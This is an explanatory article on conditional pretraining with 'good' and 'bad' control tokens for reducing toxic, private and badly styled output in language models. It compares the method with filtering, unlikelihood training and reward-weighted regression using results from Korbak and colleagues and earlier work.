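# Conditional training with control tokens for reducing toxic and undesired behaviour in language models

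## What does it mean to train a language model on labelled text?

In conditional training, every stretch of a language model's training text carries a label, such as "good" or "bad", and the model learns what text looks like under each label. A developer who later wants acceptable text puts the "good" label in front of the request. The aim is to keep the model from producing insults, private data or careless code. Conditional training keeps such text in the training data, while other methods with the same aim often begin by removing it.

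### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at each position gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text x made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, these predictions multiply together:

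p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Standard pretraining makes this product as large as possible over the whole corpus, so researchers also call it maximum likelihood estimation, or MLE. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Most developers then finetune it, which means training it for a shorter time on chosen data.

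The formula has no term for whether a text deserves imitation. If the corpus contains insults, a model that predicts it well must give insults some probability. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much toxic text there was in two collections of web pages, each with about 8 million documents. One was the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and the other was an open replica called OpenWebText. An automatic scorer rated 4.3% of the first and 2.1% of the second as toxic, or roughly 340,000 and 170,000 documents. OpenAI had already excluded pages from a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums. The researchers also had five models generate text without a prompt, and within 100 attempts each could be expected to produce at least one passage above the scorer's toxicity threshold.

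Language models also pick up private data and poor code from their training text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that models sometimes reproduce passages of this text word for word, which is a privacy problem when a passage contains someone's email address or social security number. The most likely continuation of a sloppy program is more sloppy code, so a model tends to write that even if the programmer wanted something better.

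### Toxicity, Perspective API and Detoxify

"Toxicity" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The definition comes from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, which counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make others leave the conversation. Because the definition is about manners and their effect on readers, it doesn't cover politely worded medical misinformation.

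Jigsaw built the definition into Perspective API, a free web service launched in 2017. A user sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. The score comes from a neural network classifier trained on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to grade the output of language models. The service runs until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, anyone who wants to repeat the older experiments will need stored scores or a different scorer.

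Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, since Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier's output. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, a proportion found in no real corpus. The objection matters most for figures such as the 4.3% above, because toxic text is rare on the web and pages that score 0.5 are probably toxic much less than half the time. It matters less when a study compares two models using the same version of the scorer, and most of the evidence on conditional training comes from such comparisons. Gehman and colleagues also checked the scores by hand, and their judgements agreed with the scorer's for 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 passages from GPT-2.

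Detoxify is the most used open alternative to Perspective. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. It comes as several classifiers, each trained on data from a public competition organised by Jigsaw. Korbak and colleagues used the one trained on a collection called Civil Comments. Hanu explains in *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and that the label combines their ratings. Because Detoxify learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from this data, its agreement with Perspective is not fully independent confirmation.

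In this literature, "human feedback" usually refers to these classifiers. Korbak and colleagues call their family of methods "pretraining with human feedback", but a classifier, not people, scored their corpus of 3.32 billion tokens, sentence by sentence. It had learned from people's ratings of some online comments. For private data, the researchers used a program that looks for names of people and places and for patterns such as phone numbers. For code, they used a checker that counts violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the Python language, so the only human judgement came from the people who wrote the guide. All of these are scorers, meaning classifiers or rules that rate how desirable a stretch of text is. Papers that use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect rewards, call the scorer a reward function.

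### From p(text) to p(text | label)

A standard language model learns p(text), the probability of each possible text. A conditional model learns p(text | label), the probability of each text given that it carries a certain label. If the scorer sorts a corpus into good and bad, the two are related as follows:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Standard pretraining learns the overall mixture of "good" and "bad" text. Conditional training learns the two kinds separately, so a developer can request one without the other. A standard model that perfectly imitated the corpus in which 4.3% of documents score as toxic would produce a toxic document about 4% of the time. A perfect conditional model given the "good" label would produce none, as judged by the scorer that assigned the labels. Real models imitate imperfectly, and how far they fall short has to be measured.

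The change to the training procedure is small. With c for the label, the product becomes

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

and in a modern model c is simply one more token, a control token, placed in front of the text it describes. Nothing in the objective penalises bad text. The names of the labels mean nothing to the model at the start either, and "A" and "B" would do as well. What the model can pick up is that different sorts of text follow different tokens. Because a single network learns both sorts, the grammar and facts it picks up from text with one label are available under the other.

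### Labels before 2023

The idea began as a way to control style. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews and labelled each with six properties: length, sentiment, which aspect of the film it discussed, and whether it was professional, personal or descriptive. Some labels came from the review website's records and others from crude rules, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". To generate text, they requested a combination of these properties, such as a short, negative, personal sentence about the plot.

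Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better), was 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with correct labels. Replacing the label for personal voice with its opposite raised perplexity to 27.5, worse than having no labels, which shows that the model was relying on that label. Swapping positive for negative sentiment raised it only to 24.3, so the model had learned some labels much better than others.

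Ficler and Goldberg also trained separate models on only the sentences that had the requested properties. When they requested one or two properties and many sentences matched, the separate model could predict better than the conditional model. As they added properties, fewer sentences matched, and the conditional model predicted better because it had learned from all the sentences.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, moved the technique into pretraining. Salesforce's CTRL model had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Its labels, called control codes, mostly named the source of a text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Each training sequence began with the code for its source, so a user could later request text in the style of that source. Users could also narrow the request, for example by specifying a review's rating.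 A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case. The labels took almost no work to obtain because they came with the data, but apart from the star ratings, they recorded a text's source rather than its quality.

Gehman and colleagues applied the idea to toxicity as one of several baselines for a new test, RealToxicityPrompts, which has since become a standard benchmark. They scored sentences from OpenWebText with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the test's roughly 100,000 prompts, of which some 22,000 are themselves toxic. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores the continuations. The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations,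 averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

On the second measure, toxicity probability, GPT-2 scored 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If all prompts carried the same risk, a chance of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce that figure, so it does not mean that half of the continuations were toxic. Results from different years are hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing each update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of the same prompts that labelled 49% fewer of them toxic.

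For the baseline with labels, the researchers took GPT-2 after its pretraining and trained it further on about 150,000 documents, each preceded by a token marking it as toxic or non-toxic. At generation they put the non-toxic token in front of the prompt. For comparison they gave another copy of GPT-2 a similar amount of further training on non-toxic documents only. The toxicity probabilities were these:

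| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training with labels, non-toxic text requested | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Further training on non-toxic documents only | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

On this evidence, labels hardly helped, and selecting clean text worked far better. But the comparison was uneven. The labelled documents were a random sample of the corpus, so only about 2% of them, perhaps 3,000 documents, would have been toxic by the usual threshold, while the clean documents came from the least toxic 2% of the whole corpus. The labels were also used only in a brief extra round of training, after GPT-2 had already learned from millions of unlabelled pages. The experiment shows that brief training on labelled documents does little for a finished model, but it did not test the effect of using labels from the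 start.

CTRL, which had seen its source codes throughout pretraining, was given the same test. On non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.50 with the code for general web text and 0.44 with the code for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia code had made a clear difference without a prompt, but when the model had half a sentence from the web to continue, the prompt seems to have influenced the output more than the code did.

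The remaining ancestor comes from reinforcement learning, and its label records how well an attempt went. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of attempts at video games and simulated movement tasks, many of them mediocre. Each step of a recording was labelled with the sum of all rewards still to come in that attempt, and a model was trained to predict the next action from this number, the current situation and the previous steps. To generate actions, the researchers gave the model a high total and subtracted each reward as it was received. The model then produces actions that tend to go with a high total, whereas a standard method would estimate the value of each action and pick the best.

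On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer was competitive with the strongest conventional method in three and far behind in the fourth, Qbert, where it scored 15 against 104. To test whether the model was only imitating the best recordings, Chen and colleagues trained plain imitators on the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. On most movement tasks, the Decision Transformer came close to the best of these imitators, although it had trained on all the data. So asking for a high score could work about as well as training only on the best data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies difficulty with "trajectory stitching" as the method's central limitation. Stitching means combining the good opening of one attempt with the good ending of another when no single recording contains both.

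### What a developer can do with a scored corpus

Once a developer has used a scorer to find the bad parts of a corpus, the obvious option is to delete them. Google and DeepMind have both reported removing Perspective-flagged text before pretraining. Deletion needs no change to the training procedure, but the model also loses whatever else it could have learned from the deleted text.

The developer can instead pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards, which was the usual approach when Korbak and colleagues wrote. To correct the model, the developer finetunes it on carefully chosen examples or uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers supply the reward for further training. Korbak and colleagues see a weakness in this approach because large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they learned in pretraining.

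Alternatively, the developer can keep the bad text and label it. To do this, Korbak and colleagues combined control codes like CTRL's with an automatic scorer like the one Gehman and colleagues had used. They labelled each sentence or line of code instead of each document.

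## How does conditional training work, step by step?

Korbak and colleagues changed the training data and kept almost everything else the same. They trained models from scratch using the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For the experiments on toxicity and private data, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. For the experiments on code, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

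### From documents to labelled segments

A program first splits each document into segments, which are sentences in the toxicity and private-data experiments and lines in the code experiment. Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, so the researchers gave it single sentences, which they split with spaCy, an open-source text-processing library.

The scorer gives the i-th segment, xⁱ, a reward R(xⁱ), and higher is better. In each experiment the reward is a measure of something bad with a minus sign in front:

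- For toxicity, it is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, according to Detoxify.
- For private data, it is minus the number of private items per character. Besides people, places and phone numbers, the detector counts organisations, email and postal addresses, credit card and social security numbers, number plates, dates of birth, web addresses and login details.
- For code, it is minus the number of PEP 8 violations per character.

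The best possible reward is therefore zero. A segment gets the label cⁱ = good if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and cⁱ = bad otherwise, where t is a threshold the developer chooses.

The paper's list of settings gives the toxicity threshold as 0.00056, but this is evidently a limit on the toxicity probability itself, so t is −0.00056 on the reward scale. With a positive t, the rule would never produce a "good" label, because no reward is above zero. The Hugging Face download page for the finished toxicity model, *hungry_saha*, also lists the threshold as a positive number. For private data and code, t is 0, so a single detected item or violation makes a segment bad.

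Suppose a document has three sentences, with toxicity probabilities invented for the example:

| Sentence | Toxicity probability | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0002 | −0.0002 | good |
| Whoever wrote the timetable can't count. | 0.03 | −0.03 | bad |
| The next one came at noon. | 0.0004 | −0.0004 | good |

If GOOD and BAD stand for the two control tokens, the model trains on this string:

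> GOOD The bus was late again. BAD Whoever wrote the timetable can't count. GOOD The next one came at noon.

Each control token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary, separate from the English words "good" and "bad". GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens grows by two.

### How strict is the threshold?

Most people would not call the second sentence toxic, and it would not count as toxic under the usual cut-off of 0.5. The threshold of 0.00056 is almost 900 times lower. Korbak and colleagues explained in an online discussion of the paper that they preferred to err on the side of caution. Only the safest 5% or so of sentences were labelled "good" and the rest were labelled "bad", so "bad" here mostly means "not among the very safest". When the researchers requested "bad" text, the models tended to produce toxic output, but not always.

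A stricter threshold leaves fewer borderline sentences in the "good" text, but it also gives the model fewer examples to learn from. If the 5% of sentences labelled "good" are of average length, they contain roughly 170 million of the corpus's 3.32 billion tokens.

To test this trade-off, Korbak and colleagues trained models with several thresholds and used two measures to choose the best threshold. The first was the misalignment score, the average amount of undesired content in the model's output, as measured by the same scorer that had labelled the training text. The second, a rough indicator of general ability, was how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The best threshold by these measures may not be the best for a different scorer or a larger model.

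### The training objective

For a document x with |x| segments, the objective is

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, c^|x|, x^|x|)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole labelled sequence. (This is equation 5 in the paper, which prints the first label as cⁱ, evidently a slip for c¹.) Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum of L over all documents as large as possible. Since the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the objective separates into two terms for each segment:

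L(x) = Σᵢ [ log π(cⁱ | everything before it) + log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything before it) ]

The second term is ordinary next-token prediction, with the label as part of the context. The first term comes from treating the labels as text, so the model also has to predict each label before seeing the sentence. In the example, it has to estimate from "The bus was late again" whether an acceptable sentence will follow. Predicting labels is a small part of the training, at one token per segment, but it is why generation needs an extra precaution.

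According to the documentation for the researchers' code, copied on ecosyste.ms as *pretraining-with-human-feedback*, standard and conditional training use the same loss function, a thin wrapper around the one in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Conditional training only needs an additional dataset setting. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method and, in each of the three experiments, ended up with the same values for both methods.

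### Generating text after "good"

To generate a passage, the program gives the model GPT-2's marker for the start of a new document, followed by the "good" token. For toxicity and private data, the program sets the probabilities of both control tokens to zero at every step and stops when the passage ends or reaches 128 tokens. It also raises the probabilities of the likelier tokens and excludes the least likely ones, which together hold about 10% of the probability.

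Blocking the control tokens matters because the model has learned to write a label before nearly every sentence. Without the block, it would finish its first sentence and then generate the next label itself. In the toxicity experiment, 95% of the training labels were "bad", so the model could easily generate that label and continue with text that fits it.

The block also means that only the first sentence of a generated passage has a label, whereas nearly every training sentence had its own. Later sentences are acceptable only if the first label still influences them. The researchers scored whole passages and found low toxicity, which suggests that this influence largely persists.

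For Python code, Korbak and colleagues block only the "bad" token. The model can then write "good" before each new line, as in its training data, and they delete these tokens afterwards. They don't explain why they treat code differently from ordinary text. One likely reason is that lines of code are short, so a single label at the top would have to cover many more segments. But for HumanEval, a test in which the model writes Python functions that must pass a set of checks, they put "good" at the front and block both tokens.

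When a user supplies a prompt, the developer has to decide where the label goes. In tests with hostile prompts, the researchers put "good" before the prompt and let the model continue. If the prompt is an insult, the label is false for the text right after it, which doesn't quite match the training data. The settings on Hugging Face for the RealToxicityPrompts test put the label after the prompt, so it describes only what the model is about to write. But those prompts are incomplete sentences, so the label falls in the middle of a sentence, where the model never saw one in training.

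### What a request for "good" text means

Bayes' rule relates the probability of a sentence under the "good" label to its probability in the corpus as a whole:

p(x | good) = p(x) × p(good | x) / p(good)

The denominator is the same for every sentence, so p(x | good) is proportional to p(x) × p(good | x). A standard language model learns the first factor, which is how likely people are to write the sentence. The second factor is either 1 or 0, because the scorer and the threshold give each sentence a definite label (leaving aside a few sentences that have no label). An ideal conditional model therefore assigns zero probability to every sentence that fails the threshold and scales up the probabilities of the rest. With 5% of sentences labelled "good", each of them becomes 20 times as probable.

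Suppose three sentences have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 in the corpus, only the first two are labelled "good", and 5% of the corpus has that label. Given the "good" label, their probabilities become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The first is still twice as likely as the second, even if the second has a lower toxicity score, because training doesn't reward the model for being more inoffensive than the threshold requires. The model continues to imitate the way people write. A method that trained it to maximise reward would push it towards whatever sentences the scorer rates highest, however odd.

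In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) applies this reading to alignment in general, meaning any attempt to make a model behave as people want. The pretrained model is the prior, or what one believes before seeing the evidence, and people's preferences are the evidence that updates it. Finetuning makes this update after the model has learned the prior, while conditional training learns the updated distribution directly, alongside the distribution of all other text.

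The model learns the second factor, p(good | x), from the scorer's labels, so it also learns the scorer's quirks. With a threshold as low as 0.00056, small differences in score decide the label, and some of them may reflect a sentence's subject rather than its toxicity. If Detoxify gives slightly higher scores to any sentence about crime or illness, a request for "good" text will also steer the model away from those subjects.

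### What the model learns from "bad" text

Sentences labelled "bad" and "good" adjust the same parameters. The sentence about the timetable contains a subject, a verb and a negation, so learning to predict it improves the model's grammar under either label. The label helps with prediction only where the two kinds of text differ. In the toxicity experiment, about 95% of the corpus was labelled "bad", so most of what the model learned about English must have come from that text.

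The private-data experiment best shows how conditional training lets a model learn facts from text labelled "bad". "Paris is the capital of France" names two places, so a detector that works as intended finds two private items and the sentence is labelled "bad". Deleting all such sentences would remove much of the geography and history in the corpus. With conditional training, the model still learns to associate Paris with France. It will tend not to mention either when a developer requests "good" text, but the knowledge remains available for other uses, such as later finetuning.

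The model also needs "bad" text to learn how "bad" wording differs from "good" wording. Because labels alternate within a document, many "good" sentences come straight after "bad" ones. Filtering out toxic text would remove these examples of how to continue acceptably from an unpleasant start, which the model has to do when a user's prompt is toxic.

Korbak and colleagues write that conditional training "decouples representation learning and generation". The model has to represent the whole corpus, but a developer can choose which part of it to generate. The training objective doesn't guarantee that knowledge carries over from one label to the other, and a large enough network could in principle learn the two kinds of text almost separately. In experiments, though, the conditional models did about as well as the standard ones on most tests of language understanding, which is evidence that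 knowledge does carry over.

### Why label each sentence, and why leave some unlabelled?

CTRL had put one code at the start of each training sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked "substantially better", though they give no figures for the comparison. This may be because segment labels are more accurate. If a web page has 40 sentences and one is an insult, a single label for the page either marks 39 harmless sentences as bad or marks the insult as good, while sentence labels can mark only the insult as bad. Sentence labels also sit close to the text they describe, instead of hundreds of tokens earlier.

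The drawback is that the scorer sees each sentence without its context. "I hope they succeed" is harmless on its own, but not after a sentence about people planning a murder. The researchers point out that code has a related problem, because whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it. PEP 8, for instance, requires two blank lines before a function.

Labelling sentences also made the comparison with filtering less even, because the researchers filtered whole documents. Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" in his thesis. Unlike labelling, cutting single sentences out of documents would leave gaps, and he would have needed further changes to make a model trained on such text produce complete documents.

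The researchers left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's, with a negligible increase in undesired output. They suspect this is because of how they measured the distance between the two models. They took passages written by GPT-3, put a single "good" token in front of each, and checked how well their model predicted them. These passages have no labels between sentences, unlike the text a model sees in training when every sentence is labelled. If they are right, part of the improvement comes from the way they measured distance rather than from a more capable model. But users' prompts don't contain control tokens either, so training on some unlabelled sentences should also help in ordinary use.

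### What does it cost to score a corpus?

To produce the labels, a scorer must process the entire corpus before training starts. Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining. The scorer can be much smaller than the language model, and earlier work on learning from human feedback had found that using a smaller scorer does little harm. Developers can also speed up scoring by training a small model to copy a larger scorer or by storing the scorer's parameters with less numerical precision.

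Their own experiment was not a good example of this, since Detoxify has about as many parameters as the model they trained. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so scoring would have added roughly a third to the computation for one training run. With the same scorer, the proportion falls as the language model grows, to about 0.4% for a model with 10 billion parameters. A larger scorer raises the proportion, and one commenter in the online discussion estimated about 10% if a language model of the previous generation did the scoring.

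Another commenter objected that finetuning an existing model is still much easier than labelling a corpus and training from scratch. Korbak and colleagues replied that a developer has to score the corpus only once and can reuse the scores for any number of training runs. The threshold is applied to the stored scores, so trying a stricter one means training another model but not rescoring the corpus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the model keeps producing new text that needs new scores. Korbak and colleagues concede that pretraining usually requires many more calls to the scorer overall. A developer can reduce that number by labelling only part of the corpus, as Google did with PaLM 2.

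## How did conditional training compare with other ways of using the same labels?

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training, which puts a label in front of each sentence, with four other ways of using a scored corpus. One deletes low-scoring documents, another trains the model to make low-scoring sentences less likely, and the other two, borrowed from reinforcement learning, weight each sentence according to its score. The baseline was a model from standard pretraining, which ignores the scores.

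The researchers compared every method on all three tasks (toxicity, private data and code style), using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for that size according to scaling research of the time. They chose any settings specific to a rival method in the same way as the threshold for conditional training.

### The four rivals

Filtering is the simplest of them. For a document x, the objective is

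L(x) = log π(x) if avg R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

where avg R(x) is the average reward of the document's sentences or lines. A document above the threshold counts exactly as it would in standard pretraining. A document below it contributes nothing, so the researchers left it out. In the online discussion, Korbak and colleagues explained that they kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and went through them about four times, which gave the filtered model as many training tokens as the others.

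The limits were strict. In the toxicity experiment, a document's average toxicity probability had to stay below 0.00078, so a single sentence rated 0.9 would disqualify any document with fewer than about 1,150 sentences. For private data, the limit was 0.000286 items per character, or roughly one name, place or web address in every 3,500 characters, which would exclude most journalism and history. For code, the limit was about one style violation per 420 characters.

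Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when their model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They added a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of selected tokens, such as words that have already appeared. Korbak and colleagues applied this term to every token in a low-scoring segment:

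L(x) = Σ log π(xⁱ | everything before it), over segments with R(xⁱ) > t
  + α Σ log(1 − π(token | everything before it)), over the tokens of all other segments

The number α sets the strength of the second term. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.01, the logarithm is about −0.01 and training barely corrects it. At a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is −2.3. Training therefore makes the largest corrections to the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, and in an unpleasant sentence these are often ordinary words. In "Whoever wrote the timetable can't count", the word "the" would probably get a larger correction than "count".

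In the original method, Welleck and colleagues penalised unwanted tokens while still training the model to predict the token that came next in the text. The version for low-scoring text penalises that next token itself, so the model learns not to write it there but gets no example of what to write instead.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps the standard objective and multiplies each segment's contribution by a weight:

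L(x) = Σᵢ log π(xⁱ | everything before it) × exp(R(xⁱ)/β)

A segment with the best possible reward, zero, has a weight of 1. The weight shrinks as the reward falls, and it shrinks faster when β is small. The researchers used β = 1 for toxicity, so a sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 has a reward of −1 and a weight of about 0.37. The model still learns to imitate that sentence, but less strongly.

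Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) compares each reward with the reward one would have expected. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed it as a simple method for reinforcement learning, including from fixed sets of recorded data, and demonstrated it on simulated characters learning to move. In the version for language models, the network has an extra output V, which estimates at every token what reward the current segment will get. The advantage is the difference between the real reward and this estimate, A = R − V, and it takes the place of the reward in the weight:

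L(x) = α Σ log π(token | everything before it) × exp(A/β) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R)²

Both sums run over all tokens in the document. The second trains V by penalising its squared errors, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose a polite sentence appears in the middle of an angry argument, where V estimated a reward of −0.2. The sentence's actual reward is close to zero, so its advantage is about 0.2 and, with β = 1, its weight is about 1.22. In a cookery book, V's estimate for the same sentence would already be close to zero, so the weight would be about 1.

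### Misalignment score, distance from GPT-3 and the Pareto frontier

To measure undesired content, the researchers had each model write 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt. The misalignment score is the average of the scorer's ratings for these passages.

General ability is harder to measure in a model this small, and the main stand-in was its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3. KL divergence expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers drew N = 4,096 passages of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 and computed

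D = (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(xₙ) / π(xₙ) ]

where p is the probability that GPT-3 gives to a passage and π is the probability that the small model gives to it. If GPT-3 gives a passage a thousand times the probability that the small model does, that passage adds about 6.9 to the sum. A divergence of zero would mean that the two models make identical predictions. For code, Codex took GPT-3's place. This was a 12-billion-parameter programming model, also from OpenAI.

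The reasoning is that GPT-3 was far more capable, so a model that makes similar predictions has probably learned more about language. Korbak and colleagues also found that the measure detected the worst failures, such as models repeating themselves or producing very little variety.

They acknowledge that measuring divergence from GPT-3 favours standard pretraining. GPT-3 learned by imitating its corpus, so some of the passages it generates contain insults and a great many contain names. An ideal conditional model that follows the "good" label would give those passages zero probability, and its divergence would be infinite even if it had lost no knowledge. Divergence therefore overstates how much the other methods lose relative to standard pretraining. It compares those methods with each other more fairly, though it still favours a method that barely changes a model's output.

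One method may do better than another on misalignment but worse on divergence. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. Suppose method A has a misalignment of 2 and a divergence of 5, method B has 4 and 3, and method C has 4 and 6, where lower is better for both. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because A is better on both measures. The choice between A and B depends on how much ability a developer would give up for cleaner output.

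### Results on toxicity, private data and code style

On toxicity, standard pretraining had an average misalignment score of 0.0141 and conditional training had 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. If every toxic passage scored 1 on Detoxify and the rest scored 0, this would be a drop from 58 toxic passages in 4,096 to four or five. With so little toxicity left, a handful of passages can change the ratio noticeably, so "roughly tenfold" is a safer description. The improvement was similarly large for the worst passages, as measured by the expected highest score among 25 samples.

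Conditional training also stayed closer to GPT-3 on this task than the other four methods did, so it beat them on both measures. Filtering came second on misalignment. Gehman and colleagues had found the reverse, that training on selected clean text worked better than using labels, but they trained GPT-2 with labels only in a short extra round, whereas here the labels were present from the start.

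On private data, conditional training again had the lowest misalignment score, 0.0013, or about one detected item per 770 characters. It was on the frontier, but another method stayed closer to GPT-3. Filtering had the second-lowest misalignment score but the largest divergence from GPT-3. The filtered corpus contained almost no names, so it prepared the model poorly for predicting GPT-3's passages, which contain many.

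On code style, filtering had a lower misalignment score than conditional training but again had the largest divergence. Both methods were on the frontier. (One caption in the paper describes conditional training as strictly the best on this task, which contradicts the main text.) Conditional training was the only method on the frontier in all three tasks, which is the main reason the researchers preferred it. The misalignment scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have improved both methods further.

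Unlikelihood training had the most varied results across tasks. It greatly reduced toxicity, and on that task it also made the model more resistant to hostile prompts than any other method did, but it had only a slight effect on private data and code style. The effect on code was probably small because the researchers set the penalty's weight, α, to 0.01, a hundredth of its value for toxicity, presumably because stronger penalties did too much damage. For private data α was 1, as for toxicity, and the researchers don't explain the weak result.

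A later experiment supports the suspicion that unlikelihood training works less well when it penalises ordinary text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 1B, an open model, on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Applying the unlikelihood term to all possibly toxic sentences made the model slightly worse, so they restricted it to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. Even then, the model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.4 for a model trained on all the text in the standard way. A milder variant, which let the model read the toxic tokens without training it to predict them, had a perplexity of 17.1. Korbak and colleagues had set their toxicity limit for unlikelihood training at 0.00078. The limits aren't directly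 comparable because the scorers differ, but the 2023 training must have penalised far more harmless sentences.

The two regression methods did poorly, lowering the misalignment score only slightly and losing a significant amount of ability. For reward-weighted regression on toxicity, the weights limit the possible reduction. They range from 1 down to 0.37, so even a model that learned the reweighted corpus perfectly could be at most 2.7 times less toxic on average than a model of the original corpus. From a starting score of 0.0141, the lowest it could reach would be about 0.005, nearly five times the score of conditional training. A smaller β would allow a larger reduction, but the model would also learn less from moderately rated text.

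On private data, the published setting is β = 10. At that value, a 60-character sentence with two names would have a weight of 0.997, so the method would be almost identical to standard pretraining. That would explain why the method had so little effect, but not why the model lost ability, so one of the printed values may be wrong.

Advantage-weighted regression has a different weakness. As the value function V gets better at estimating the reward, the advantage moves towards zero and every weight moves towards 1. Halfway through an insult, the low score is easy to predict, so the model trains on the rest of the insult at close to full weight. In reinforcement learning, comparing an action's reward with the expected reward helps to identify which action affected the outcome. But a sentence in a corpus has one score for all its words, and the words responsible for that score may come before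 the ones being weighted.

### Did the models lose ability?

Because divergence from GPT-3 is a biased measure, Korbak and colleagues also tested particular skills. In one test, LAMBADA, the model reads a passage and predicts its last word. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining in both the toxicity and private-data experiments, while the other methods generally lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity experiment. Unlikelihood training matched the standard model on private data. In the toxicity experiment, it was very good at avoiding offensive text but scored very low on LAMBADA, and a model can produce very little toxic text partly because it has become worse at producing text in general.

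GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is positive. The researchers used eight of them and finetuned each model separately for each task. Since this involves no text generation, it tests what the model learned in pretraining and not what it tends to write. These were the average scores, where higher is better:

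| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Private-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0, and a network with no pretraining scored 53.4. The researchers repeated each finetuning three times, and the standard deviation for most methods was between 0.4 and 0.9 points. On private data, the top five models are therefore too close to rank. The differences are larger on toxicity, where reward-weighted regression did little better than no pretraining.

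Part of that failure may come from how the researchers trained the regression models. A batch is the group of text sequences that a model processes before each update to its parameters. In the toxicity experiment, tuning led to batches of 1,024 for both regression methods and 64 for all the others. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the regression models had a sixteenth as many updates. On private data, where all the methods used batches of 64, the regression models' GLUE scores were close to normal. The toxicity column therefore probably overstates how much weighting harms language understanding.

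Filtering also looked better on GLUE. On private data, the filtered model diverged from GPT-3 more than any other method's model did, but its GLUE score was only 0.7 points below the standard model's. It had learned to predict a different sort of text while keeping most of its understanding of language.

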